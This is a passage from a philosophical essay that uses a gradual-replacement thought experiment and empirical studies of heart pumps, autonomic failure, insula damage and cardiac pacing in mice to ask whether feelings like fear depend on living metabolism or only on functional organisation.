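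After this stage, her body no longer needs adrenaline. A computer can keep track of how much there would have been and send the matching signals. Her brain still runs on glucose, but the glucose and the signals about its level now arrive separately. An engineer could keep the brain supplied at 5 millimoles per litre while the signals indicated 3, and Ruth would presumably feel shaky but clear-headed. That would change her functional organisation, though, because originally her brain was also short of glucose when the signals indicated 3. To preserve the organisation, the engineer has to lower the brain's glucose as well.

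Damasio considered something close to this stage in a passage of *Descartes' Error* that Thompson and Cosmelli quote. He imagined a brain without a body that received realistic inputs "at the level of the dangling nerves". He suspected that it might have some mind, but argued that the experimenter would have built a substitute body, which would confirm that a normal mind needs the kind of inputs a body provides. He also doubted that the inputs could match the variety of bodily states that a brain triggers as it evaluates things.

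The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He argued that if the inputs match exactly, the brain should work normally, and if they don't, nobody has carried out the experiment as described. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by arguing that identical inputs do not guarantee identical brain states, since the result also depends on the brain's prior state. This is true, and in the model N(t + 1) depends on N(t) as well as on the signals. But the replacement argument already allows for this, because Chalmers requires the original and the isomorph to be in corresponding states, and Ruth's brain begins the stage in the state it was in before.

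Shapiro's point therefore helps the functionalist. At this stage, Ruth loses the direct contact between her nerves and the living interior of her body. Someone who thinks she now feels less has to say that this contact contributed something to her fear besides the signals it produced.

### Neuromodulators and glia

Neuromodulators are brain chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often across large areas, whereas other chemical messengers act mainly at a single junction between two cells. Noradrenaline, a close relative of adrenaline, is one example. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, Thagard (2002) criticises almost all computational models of the mind for ignoring such molecules. He argues that hormones and other chemicals make a real difference to what the brain computes, and that this matters for explaining emotion. His argument is a good reason to include them in the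 list of components, but not yet a reason to think that nothing else could do their work, because it emphasises their contribution to computation.

The fourth stage replaces these chemicals, along with the glial cells. The substitutes have to affect each neuron as the chemicals would have at that place and time, which is more complicated than passing messages along wires. Nitric oxide, for example, spreads freely through cell membranes. Godfrey-Smith notes that neurons, glial cells and blood vessels all release it and take it up, and he argues from this that the brain's information processing can't be cleanly separated from its metabolism. A device that tracked only what neurons sent one another would miss part of what nitric oxide does.

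If the substitutes work, Ruth becomes as alert and frightened as before, at least in what she does and says. Her neurons no longer work in their original chemical surroundings, but they are still alive and burning glucose.

### The energy chemistry inside neurons

In the last stage, an electrical supply replaces the chemistry that powers the neurons. Cells normally use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, a molecule that powers most of their work, including building new parts. Now electricity powers the neurons' signalling, and external machines replace their worn-out parts. The neurons send the same signals as before but no longer produce themselves. The argument has to assume that a neuron's signalling can be separated this neatly from its chemistry, which is open to serious doubt.

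This series removes metabolism last, whereas Chalmers's starts removing it at the first step, because a chip that replaces a neuron removes its metabolism along with everything else. If experience changed in his series, nobody could tell which loss was responsible. The longer series at least separates the loss of the living process from any loss of signals, which should be preserved throughout.

Ruth became confused when her glucose was low. A brain that runs on electricity would not otherwise do this, so the electrical supply must make her neurons falter whenever her glucose is low. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The artificial supply would not produce those compounds, but it would still have to trigger the firing, because other neurons respond to that firing. In the model, h(B)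 now includes every effect that a neuron's own energy supply has on its activity.

### What Ruth is afraid of at the end

Suppose someone gives Ruth the insulin again after the fifth stage. A sensor registers it, and a computer calculates that her blood glucose would be falling from 5 to 3. Her brain receives the signals for low glucose. She says she feels shaky and is afraid of passing out, and she reaches for a sugary drink. A second sensor registers the sugar, the computed figure rises, and she calms down, although none of the sugar has fuelled her brain.

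If the replacement has preserved Ruth's functional organisation completely, she is right to fear that she might pass out, even though there is no glucose to run out. As the computed figure falls, the supply makes her neurons falter, and if the figure falls far enough she will lose consciousness, just as she would have before. The danger now comes from a rule in the device. An engineer could delete that rule and leave her better off, whereas nobody could free the original Ruth from needing fuel.

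Engineers could also connect the signals to her battery. A full battery might produce the signal for 5 millimoles per litre, and a battery at 60 per cent the signal for 3. A real fall in her power supply would then frighten Ruth before it posed any danger. On a different scale, the signal for 3 could mean that the battery was nearly flat. As long as the signals rose and fell in the same pattern, her brain would go through the same states in every version, though the signals would have different causes.

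These versions differ in what the fear is about, but that doesn't show that they differ in how it feels. Thompson and Cosmelli describe Block's example of a brain that forms by chance from drifting particles, in the same state as someone else's. Block holds that its experience would feel the same but would not represent the same things. If he is right, Ruth's fear could concern glucose at the start and a number in a computer at the end without feeling any different. Chalmers's conclusion is about how experiences feel, so a change in what they represent is not an objection to it.

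A biological naturalist may reply that the two are harder to separate in fear than in the sight of red. On this view, fear is bad because the creature has something to lose. Seth writes that living systems have "skin in the game", meaning that they constantly work to maintain themselves.

But the naturalist can't require a real danger every time someone is afraid, because people are often afraid when nothing threatens them. Someone who mistakes a fire drill for a real fire is still frightened. The requirement would have to be that whoever is afraid is the kind of thing that can be harmed, perhaps because it stops existing unless it keeps producing itself. After the fifth stage, Ruth no longer has to keep producing herself to exist. She can still lose her memories, her friends and any future experiences, and a functionalist will say that these losses are enough to be afraid of.

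### Hungry Joe

Chalmers's Joe already has one faded bodily feeling, his headache. A more fully bodily version of the case, also a reconstruction, uses hunger. Suppose that the person at the end of the five stages feels no hunger, and that hunger fades gradually during the replacement. Call him Hungry Joe at the point when his hunger has nearly gone, and suppose that half of his neurons then run on electricity.

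Hungry Joe has missed two meals but feels only a faint emptiness that would hardly make anyone else get up. His signals match a ravenous person's, so he judges, as that person would, that his hunger is almost unbearable. He says he is starving, loses track of a conversation because he can smell someone's lunch, and offers a stranger far too much money for a sandwich. He eats it quickly and says he feels much better.

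In Chalmers's story, Joe's sights, sounds and pains all fade together. Hungry Joe's experience might fade more selectively, because a theorist can hold that feeling depends on the body without holding that vision does. On such a theory, he might see the sandwich as vividly as ever and feel almost indifferent to it, while insisting that he would do anything for it. His mistake about his hunger is, if anything, harder to understand than the original Joe's mistake, because he would have vivid experiences to compare with the faded one.

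Hunger also moves people to act, unlike the exact shade of a basketball uniform. If people eat because hunger is unpleasant, it's puzzling that Hungry Joe eats with the same urgency when he feels almost nothing unpleasant. A functionalist will take his urgency as evidence that he is hungry. A naturalist can answer that the signals make him eat, and that in ordinary people the living process that produces those signals also makes hunger unpleasant. This answer allows that hunger can affect what ordinary people do, but it implies that something else could have all the same effects. The naturalist then has to explain why hunger evolved to be unpleasant.

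Hungry Joe may also not be mistaken about hunger at all. Seth wonders whether all experience rests on a minimal, formless feeling of being alive. If so, the loss of metabolism might weaken that background feeling first and leave particular feelings such as hunger intact for longer. People seldom say anything about such a background feeling, so its fading would not make them wrong about much, and the argument from Joe would be weaker. But the suggestion is obscure, and *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* doubts that it makes sense, while noting that this may be a failure of imagination.

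### Where the functionalist and the naturalist part

No author has given a verdict on all five stages. The table shows what the two positions seem to imply, assuming every substitute works as intended. The naturalist in the right-hand column thinks feeling depends on a living process.

| What the surgeon replaces | Functionalist | Biological naturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Organs that supply and clean the blood | Ruth feels the same, because her brain gets the same supplies and signals. | She probably feels the same, because her brain and much of her body are still alive. |
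| Glands | She feels the same, wherever the hormones come from. | She probably feels the same, because the same hormones act on living tissue. |
| Nerves and blood-borne signals | She feels the same, because the signals were what the body contributed. | She may feel less, if feeling needs nerves in contact with a living interior. |
| Neuromodulators and glia | She feels the same, if each neuron is affected in the same way. | She may feel less, if the brain's own chemistry is part of the feeling. |
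| Energy chemistry inside neurons | She feels the same, because power and signals were all that metabolism provided. | She no longer feels anything, because her neurons have stopped producing themselves. |

The earliest disagreement is therefore likely to come at the third stage, but not every naturalist has a reason to object there. Damasio does, because he emphasizes that nerves work together with the living body. Solms ties feeling to a kind of regulation, so he has no reason to object at any stage. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, Block holds that nothing outside the brain is part of the minimal basis of a perceptual experience. Someone who took the same view of fear could accept the first three stages and still object when the surgeon began replacing the brain's own chemistry.

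Thompson and Cosmelli's position is less clear. They think that anything that could keep a brain working normally would amount to a surrogate body, and they say explicitly that it need only resemble our bodies in functional organisation, not in material. This suggests that they could accept artificial organs. But they also require the whole system to be self-sustaining. Ruth meets this requirement at every stage if it means only that the system regulates itself, but she meets it less and less as the series goes on if it means that the system produces its own parts.

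They also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without a body, which might go through all the right internal states without digesting anything. The comparison is weaker against Ruth than against a brain in a vat, because a stomach connected to an artificial body and filled with real food would be digesting. But a computer that calculated how much sugar a stomach would have absorbed wouldn't be digesting anything, and by the third stage some of the processes inside Ruth are calculations of this kind. Whether that matters depends on whether fear is more like digestion or the calculation.

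Schwitzgebel's two flavours of biological naturalism differ over the end of the series. A Flavor One naturalist, such as Godfrey-Smith, expects that nobody will ever meet a person who acts exactly like Ruth and feels nothing. He claims that non-living parts won't do the same things as living ones, and says he isn't ruling them out because of what they are made of. A Flavor Two naturalist can grant that Ruth would talk, plan and reach for the sugary drink exactly as before, but deny that she would be afraid. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves consciousness with no distinctive psychological role. The objection is strongest at the fifth stage, because nothing in how Ruth thinks or acts would reflect the loss of feeling.

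Seth's strong version of biological naturalism allows a different answer. On one reading, the functions that consciousness needs are defined partly by their material, as digestion is. Someone who adopts this reading can agree with the functionalist that the same functions bring the same feelings, but deny that the fifth stage preserves those functions, because self-production is one of them and the neurons have stopped doing it. A functionalist might reply that self-production doesn't count because it makes no difference to the signals, but this reply relies on describing the functions only at the level of signals.

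## What happens to feeling when bodily parts are replaced or disconnected

Nobody has undergone the series of replacements that the surgeon performs on Ruth. Some people live with a machine that pumps their blood or a computer that doses their insulin, and others have lost nerves that link the brain to the rest of the body. Their cases resemble the early stages of the series, although no researcher who studied them set out to test the replacement argument.

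Most of these cases also differ from Ruth's because her surgeon preserves every signal that reaches her brain, whereas an injury or disease removes some of them. If patients felt less fear after losing those signals, this would suggest that the signals matter to fear, which a functionalist can accept. Functionalism would be challenged only if feeling changed while all the signals stayed the same, and none of these patients meets that condition. It would be more informative if fear survived the loss of most bodily signals, because the body would then matter less to feeling than Damasio and Seth believe, and replacing organs and glands would look harmless.

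### Replaced organs and glands

C.S. was a 32-year-old man whose heart had been failing for four years. Surgeons gave him a pump to take over the work of the left ventricle, the chamber that drives blood around the body. The pump lay outside his body, on his abdomen, and beat 80 times a minute whatever he was doing. His own heart stayed in place and kept its own rhythm. Nerves carried signals from his heart to his brain, but no nerves ran to the pump, which he could feel only because it moved against his skin.

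In *The man who feels two hearts*, Couto, Salles and colleagues (2014) asked C.S. to tap a key in time with his heartbeat. They scored how closely his taps followed the pump and his own heart, from 0 for no relation to 1 if every tap came at the same point in the beat. With nothing to guide him, he scored 0.64 for the pump and 0.05 for his own heart. When he heard his own heartbeat through headphones, he followed that instead. After the sound stopped, he followed the pump again, but less closely than before.

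The researchers also recorded the small electrical response that each heartbeat produces in the brain. When C.S. paid attention to his body, this response was weaker than in five healthy men. The signals from his heart seemed to reach his brain, but attention didn't strengthen them as it did in the others.

So a machine can become the source of what a person takes to be his heartbeat. This bears on metabolism as a source of signals, and suggests that a signal doesn't have to come from living tissue to serve as information about the body. But the pump was a poor substitute by the thought experiment's standards. It didn't beat harder when C.S. was frightened, as Ruth's artificial heart must, and it added a signal through the skin without removing the one from his heart.

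It is also hard to tell whether the pump changed what C.S. felt. He did worse than healthy people at judging others' mental states, at recognising accidental pain in pictures, and at a gambling task that rewards players for learning which choices are risky. His memory, language, general intelligence and ability to recognise emotions were normal. Couto and colleagues suspected that disturbed signals from the heart caused his difficulties, but they called this highly speculative. They had only one patient and no tests from before he received the pump. He wasn't clinically depressed, but he was very anxious during testing, which could have affected the results. Someone can also misjudge other people's feelings without having weaker feelings of his own.

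Automated insulin systems come closer to the artificial glands in Ruth's second stage. A sensor tracks glucose and an algorithm adjusts the insulin dose, although the user still has to enter meals by hand. These systems don't release adrenaline when glucose falls, so they don't replace the body's warnings. They might restore the warnings indirectly, by reducing the episodes of low glucose that weaken them. This matters to patients because people who have lost awareness of low glucose have six times the usual risk of a severe episode, according to *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* (Berry, Goodman and colleagues, 2025).

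The results so far conflict. *Current and future therapies to treat impaired awareness of hypoglycemia* describes an 18-month study by Malone and colleagues in which awareness tended to improve, but the change was not statistically significant. Flatt and colleagues found that both awareness and the hormonal response to low glucose improved, but they had no control group. Burckhardt and colleagues compared people using an automated system with people using a pump and a sensor without the automation, and lowered their glucose under controlled conditions. Relative to the comparison group, those with the automated system reported more symptoms than they had at the start, but their bodies released no more adrenaline, noradrenaline or cortisol than before.

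If Burckhardt's result holds up, it complicates the idea that feeling shaky simply follows the body's warning signals. The participants had more symptoms without any recovery in the hormones that help produce them. Perhaps their brains had become more sensitive to the same signals, or their nerves carried a stronger response that the hormone measurements missed. The fuel supply is less likely to explain the change, because the researchers controlled glucose. But the symptom score counted confusion as well as trembling, so it isn't a pure measure of feeling.

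Hormone tablets are a simpler kind of replacement. People who have lost their thyroid gland take levothyroxine, a manufactured copy of one of the gland's hormones. Too little thyroid hormone can leave people tired and low, and the tablets often help, though some patients still feel unwell when their blood tests are normal. Oestrogen and testosterone treatments can also affect mood. A naturalist couldn't cite the patients who still feel unwell as evidence that feeling needs a living gland, because a daily tablet doesn't do everything the gland did. The tablets' successes don't help a functionalist show that feeling is independent of life either, because the manufactured hormone acts on living cells.

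### When the body stops reacting or loses its connection to the brain

In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange proposed that emotions are perceptions of the body's reactions. On their theory, a person feels fear because their heart is already pounding. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that animals behaved just as emotionally after he had removed their sympathetic nervous system. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* recounts this dispute and states that a key weakness of the theory is the lack of evidence that suppressing bodily feedback affects emotion.

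Unlike Cannon's animals, human patients can say what they feel. In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease, people lose the nerves that automatically control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. Someone with the disease can meet a snarling dog without the usual surge in heart rate. If James and Lange were right, such a person should feel very little fear.

Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001), in *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states*, used brain scans to compare these patients with healthy people. They were testing the theory that the brainstem first registers the state of the body, and regions of the cortex then register how that state changes with experience. The patients' brain activity differed at both levels, but the researchers found only subtle impairments in their emotional responses.

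In a later study, *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) tested the patients with pure autonomic failure and concluded that social behaviour and motivation can largely do without feedback from the body's automatic responses. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, often behave badly towards others and also have weak bodily responses, but if the weak responses explained the behaviour, people with pure autonomic failure should behave badly too. The finding also makes Couto's explanation of C.S.'s difficulties less convincing, since the patients had arguably lost more of their bodily responses than he had.

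These findings count against the strongest claims about metabolism as a source of signals, because a person seems able to have fairly normal emotions without most of the bodily reactions that usually come with them. But the disease mainly stops the brain's commands from reaching the organs. Nerves that run the other way may still carry signals to the brain from a living body that isn't reacting. Seth could add that a brain with decades of practice might keep predicting a pounding heart after the heart has stopped responding.

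Spinal cord injuries interrupt signals to and from the brain. A complete injury leaves a person with no movement or sensation below the damaged level. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a study in which Pistoia and colleagues compared people with complete injuries to healthy people. The injured group recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty assessing their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes. This fits the idea that people partly use bodily signals to tell how afraid or angry they are.

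Studies disagree about how much spinal injuries reduce feeling. *Pure Autonomic Failure*, an endnote on the website How Emotions Are Made, cites a 2004 study by Cobos and colleagues as evidence that these injuries reduce the intensity of feeling very little. The paper on breathing and freezing describes the human results as mixed, with some studies finding no clear change. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, however, cites several studies that found impaired emotional processing.

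Part of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring different things. Recognising a frightened face, rating one's own reaction to a photograph and remembering how afraid one was last year are different abilities, and an injury could affect one without the others. People with spinal injuries have also been through a frightening event, and many live with pain or low mood, so a difference between them and healthy people could have several causes.

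A more basic problem is that even a complete spinal injury doesn't fully disconnect the brain from the body. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. A man with a broken neck might still feel sick with worry partly because his stomach sends signals to his brain. Damasio thinks feeling needs nerves in contact with a living interior, and these patients have lost some of that contact but far from all of it.

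In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) nevertheless calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotional feeling "rather overwhelming". This seems too strong, given how much contact the patients' brains keep with their bodies and how mixed the spinal results are. Rolls also criticises Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions help people choose between options. This hypothesis is about decisions, and could be true even if feelings didn't depend on those reactions. For example, C.S.'s poor gambling might mean that he had lost a useful hint about which choices were risky, even if losing money felt as bad to him as to anyone else.

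### Losing the insula

The insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain, receives information about the body's condition. Its activity rises when people feel pain or emotion, and some neuroscientists came to think it was the brain's only source of feeling. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this idea in a patient who had lost both insulae to a herpes simplex infection of the brain. They reported that all aspects of the patient's feeling were intact. They suggested that feeling begins below the cortex, in parts of the brainstem that receive signals from nerves and blood, and that the cortex then connects feeling with thinking and deciding.

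A patient known as Roger allowed a more precise test. The same kind of infection had destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, nearly all of his anterior cingulate cortex (another region that researchers often link to the unpleasantness of pain) and both amygdalae, which are involved in fear. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) asked him to hold his hand in water at 0°C for as long as he could. He did this on four separate days and couldn't tell beforehand whether the water would be cold or warm.

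Roger pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, while a comparison group of 29 healthy men lasted 185 seconds. His ratings of the pain's strength and unpleasantness both reached the top of the scale in three of the four trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the other. In warm water he reported almost no pain. His facial expressions, voice and automatic bodily responses were consistent with his ratings. The researchers concluded that the missing regions aren't necessary for the suffering in pain, and may do more to limit it than to produce it.

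The comparison isn't perfect. Roger was 55, while the healthy men averaged 29, and he had severe amnesia, so the researchers had to repeat the instructions every 30 seconds. He had also fallen ill at 28, which gave the rest of his brain many years to adapt. But it would be hard to dismiss his pain, since he said it was the worst he could imagine and snatched his hand out of the water.

Besides pain, Roger seems to have kept most of his self-awareness, as Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) found in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*.

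Earlier studies of people with damage to one insula had given mixed results. Feinstein and colleagues describe six stroke patients who could feel pain but didn't seem to mind it. But the damage often extended into neighbouring regions, and nobody has replicated the finding. Other patients became more sensitive to pain after insula damage, and some developed pain they hadn't had before.

Some evidence suggests that brain damage can weaken one feeling without affecting others. Science News' *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss* describes NK, a man with brain damage who reported much milder disgust than other people at ideas such as eating chocolate shaped like faeces, though he knew that others would find them disgusting. His case makes the selective fading in Hungry Joe's story a little easier to imagine, but unlike Hungry Joe's, NK's reports changed along with his feeling.

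These patients had brain damage rather than replaced parts, and their living bodies still sent signals to the brain. Their cases matter to the third stage of the series, in which electrodes deliver those signals, because they suggest where the signals have to go. If Damasio and colleagues are right, the brainstem is the most important destination. Critchley (2009), in *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration*, gives the cortex a larger role. He thinks signals from the organs pass through several levels of the brain and ultimately give rise to feelings in the cortex. Roger's pain makes it harder to believe that feelings arise in the insula and the anterior cingulate, though other parts of his cortex had survived.

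People can also sense their heartbeat by more than one route. Couto and colleagues describe an earlier patient with damage to both the insula and the anterior cingulate who could still feel their heartbeat. When researchers numbed the skin of the patient's chest, the patient struggled to detect the heartbeat, whereas numbing made no difference to healthy people. Either route seems to be enough for noticing a heartbeat, so a surgeon who replaced one of them badly might see no change and wrongly conclude that the replacement worked.

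### Changing the heartbeat and nothing else

Patients with damaged hearts or nerves differ from healthy people in many ways, so it's hard to isolate the effect of a single signal. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided this problem by controlling the hearts of healthy mice with light. They used a virus to give the heart's muscle cells a light-sensitive protein and dressed each mouse in a small vest with a light on the chest. Each flash made the heart beat. The mice could move freely while the light drove their hearts at 900 beats a minute, in half-second bursts 1.5 seconds apart.

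The racing heart didn't seem unpleasant in itself. In a box with two sides, the mice spent as much time on the side where the pacing came on as on the other. But on a raised maze with two exposed arms, the 16 paced mice spent less time in those arms than the 16 controls. The researchers also trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water. Pacing didn't affect their pressing until one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water. The eight control mice then kept pressing at about the same rate, while the eight paced mice slowed down, and three of them didn't finish the session.

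The researchers then used a different light to silence the back part of the insula. When paced mice faced the shocks, all six with a silenced insula completed their 50 presses, compared with one of the six whose insula worked normally. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference. Silencing the insula didn't make unpaced mice bolder, so it seems to have blocked the effect of the heartbeat without calming the animals in general. This is compatible with Roger's case, because the insula might help combine a racing heart with signs of danger even if pain and fear can arise without it.

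The mouse experiment is the best evidence here that a signal from the body can contribute to something like fear, since nothing frightening caused the heart to race. The effect also depended heavily on the rest of the system, because the same heartbeat made the mice cautious on an exposed walkway but had no obvious effect in a safe box. The model of Ruth's brain and body allows for this dependence.

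When the light drove the heart at about its normal rate, 660 beats a minute, the mice behaved like the controls. Hsueh and colleagues conclude that the effect came from the faster rate rather than from the external source of the timing. This counts against the view that the origin of the signal matters, as a functionalist would expect. A naturalist can reply that the heart was still alive and only its timing was artificial.

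The study measured the mice's behavior, and avoiding open spaces isn't the same as feeling afraid. Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023) use the similarly careful term "anxiety-like state" in *Cardiac optogenetics*. It is also unclear how information about the faster heartbeat reached the brain. The pacing affected blood pressure, but Hsueh and colleagues doubt that this made the mice anxious, because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to reduce people's anxiety or leave it unchanged.

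The paper on breathing and freezing suggests that another bodily rhythm has a limited role of this kind. Brain rhythms driven by breathing helped to keep a frightened animal frozen, but didn't determine whether it froze in the first place. *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI* (Gray, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) notes that false feedback about people's bodily responses can change the emotions they attribute to themselves or to what they see. A person who hears a racing heartbeat and believes it is their own may judge a situation differently even though their heart is beating steadily. In such cases, the judgement depends on the information the brain receives. It is harder to establish whether the feeling changes too.

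### Living neurons in every case

C.S. had a mechanical pump, but the neurons that registered its beat were alive and burning glucose. So were Roger's remaining neurons and those of the people with spinal injuries and the mice. These cases therefore test what organs and signals contribute to feeling, but not whether the metabolism inside neurons is part of it. Someone who holds Seth's strong version of biological naturalism could have predicted all of these results.

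More patients of the same kind wouldn't help, because medicine can't remove a neuron's metabolism and leave its signals in place. Naturalists and functionalists both expect people to lose consciousness without glucose or oxygen. A naturalist may say this happens because metabolism is part of feeling, while a functionalist can explain it by the fact that neurons without power can't send signals. Telling the two explanations apart would require neurons like Ruth's after the fifth stage, which signal normally without producing themselves.

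## Whether a non-living part could do everything a living part does

After the fifth stage, Ruth's neurons signal normally without producing themselves. Nobody has built such a neuron, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could. If they are right, the duplicate premise is false, and Ruth would start to act differently at some point in the series, whether or not her feelings changed.

### What neurons do besides firing

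Chalmers's chips take in signals from neighbouring neurons and send signals back. Living neurons also influence one another in less tidy ways. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) quotes a list by Block that includes some of them. Some chemical messengers seep slowly into the fluid around the cells, and many kinds of molecule pass straight from one neuron to another through channels called gap junctions. Block says it may be difficult or impossible to simulate all this in real time in a small space. He then sets the problem aside because his main objection is that the argument begs the question.

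Nitric oxide also makes a neuron harder to replace with a chip. Godfrey-Smith notes that it affects how connections between neurons change and where neurons place their receptors for other chemicals. Because the gas gets inside cells, the chip would need a sensor for it, a supply to release, and a running estimate of what it would have done inside the missing neuron.

The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks such cases are typical. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that evolution has entangled the brain's handling of information with its metabolism. For example, neurons and glial cells use ATP as a signal as well as a fuel. A surgeon who switched Ruth's neurons to electricity would remove that signal along with the fuel, and would have to restore the signal. Cao argues that philosophers usually illustrate functionalism with single-purpose functions, such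 as catching mice, which a trap made of almost any suitable material can perform. She argues that far fewer materials could perform the brain's entangled functions.

Entanglement doesn't by itself make a duplicate impossible. An engineer could split ATP's two jobs between two devices, one that supplies power and one that releases ATP as a messenger. But neurons respond to a great many chemicals with overlapping effects, and the engineer would have to do this for all of them. The engineer could try to calculate the effects instead, but Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. A simulation of all these effects could therefore be possible in theory but impossible, under the actual laws of nature, in the time and space available.

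Neurons also change as they work, so a neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds differently each time. Godfrey-Smith argues that these changes are more than noise because learning can build on them, whereas engineers design computers to change as little as possible as they run. Cao suggests counting a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output, since they affect how it will respond later. By that standard, a chip that matched one of Ruth's neurons perfectly on Monday could be wrong by Friday if it didn't change as the neuron would have. If Ruth had repeated episodes of low glucose, her substitute parts would have to become less responsive to them, as living parts do.

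All these details depend on the physics of metabolism at the scale of nanometres. Godfrey-Smith reports the biophysicist Peter Hoffman's view that devices like those in a cell can work completely autonomously only at that scale, because energy there changes so readily between chemical, electrical and kinetic forms. An engineer would also have no short list of reactions to copy. Real chemicals have side reactions, so the earliest metabolisms were probably complicated too, and life began when a disorderly chemistry became more orderly.

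This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could make a large, dry machine that maintains itself as a cell does. It is a weaker reason to doubt signal-preserving replacement, because Ruth's surgeon doesn't need parts that maintain themselves.

### Rhythms that spread across the brain

Neurons also produce electrical activity on a much larger scale, which electrodes can detect as brain waves. These waves come partly from ions that cross cell membranes without making a neuron fire, so chips that reproduced only the firing would leave some of this activity out. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on these large-scale rhythms combined with the point-to-point signals between neurons.

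Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. A fly's brain activity followed the flicker of whichever object it was attending to, usually the larger one. The researchers then trained the fly to associate the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in its brain. After that, the fly attended to the smaller object more often, and a faster brain rhythm, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronized with that object's flicker. In an earlier experiment, activity in the same range was much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

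These experiments link the rhythm to attention, but they don't show that it contributes anything beyond the firing of the neurons involved. Block has also objected that modern electric lights expose people's brains to flicker at many frequencies, and that this flicker ought to have obvious effects on consciousness if large-scale rhythms mattered a great deal to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

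He also thinks the rhythms could explain why experience comes as a whole, with the object of attention standing out against a background of bodily awareness, mood and energy level. Ruth's shakiness, for example, might affect how everything looks and sounds to her. But even if feeling needs such rhythms, it may not need metabolism. Godfrey-Smith allows that engineers might build a system with similar rhythms and that it might not have to be alive, although it would need different hardware from today's computers.

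### Spikes that protect the neuron

A neuron that fires for metabolic reasons would be the most direct link between metabolism and signalling. Neurons often fire without any input, which seems wasteful because each electrical pulse, or spike, uses energy. In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis and protect from reactive oxygen species*, Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose that some of this firing protects the neuron from toxic by-products of its own metabolism.

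Mitochondria, structures inside cells, make ATP by passing electrons along a chain and recharging ADP, the spent form of ATP. Some electrons escape from the chain and form reactive oxygen species, which are toxic in large amounts. More electrons escape when a neuron is very busy, because more are moving. More may also escape when it is idle, because it uses little ATP, so ADP runs short and the chain stalls. A spike uses up ATP, which supplies fresh ADP and gets the chain moving again.

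Chintaluri and Vogels turn this into a rule. In their simplest model, a neuron's excitability depends on a metabolic signal M:

M = R × (A − A₀)

R is the level of reactive oxygen species, A is the level of ATP, and A₀ is the ATP level at which R is lowest. An idle neuron has plenty of ATP and a lot of reactive oxygen species, so M is high. If M rises above an upper threshold, the neuron fires without input. An exhausted neuron has too little ATP, so M is negative. If M falls below a lower threshold, the neuron doesn't fire even when it receives input.

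They then built a network of 10,000 simulated neurons with a similar mechanism. When they switched off the external input, activity collapsed. The idle neurons' metabolic signals rose until a few neurons fired, and these set off others, so activity returned in bursts. This firing looked just like firing driven by external input, and only the neurons' metabolic state differed.

All this is a hypothesis supported by models, not observation. Researchers had seen idleness raise reactive oxygen in other kinds of cell but never in neurons. The closest experimental support comes from fruit flies, in which reactive oxygen alters a potassium channel in certain neurons that control sleep, making them fire faster. Chintaluri and Vogels suggest testing the hypothesis directly by silencing Purkinje cells, which are neurons that fire spontaneously. If the hypothesis is right, ATP and reactive oxygen should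 build up in the silenced cells, and the cells should die sooner.

If the hypothesis is right, Ruth's electrical supply has to trigger these spikes too, and the simulated network suggests how it could. Its 10,000 neurons had no mitochondria, so a number represented each neuron's metabolic state, and the neuron fired when that number was high. Metabolic spikes therefore don't show that only a metabolising part could reproduce them, although in a device that worked this way the spikes would not serve their purpose of protecting mitochondria.

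### The cost in energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, makes a more general case. He argues that processing information depends on energy, and energy depends on materials, so processing information depends on materials. He admits that this isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He uses the phrase to mean that changes in the material cause important changes in the processing, which is surely true. But a torch's light depends on its battery in the same sense, and torches work with several kinds of battery, so this kind of dependence doesn't show that only one material will work.

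Thagard objects to gradual replacement because he expects that a surgeon would struggle to coordinate chips with neurons, which differ in size, timing and how they use energy. He also cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of 2020. That is about the output of a nuclear power plant, and 25 million times the brain's power use of around 20 watts.

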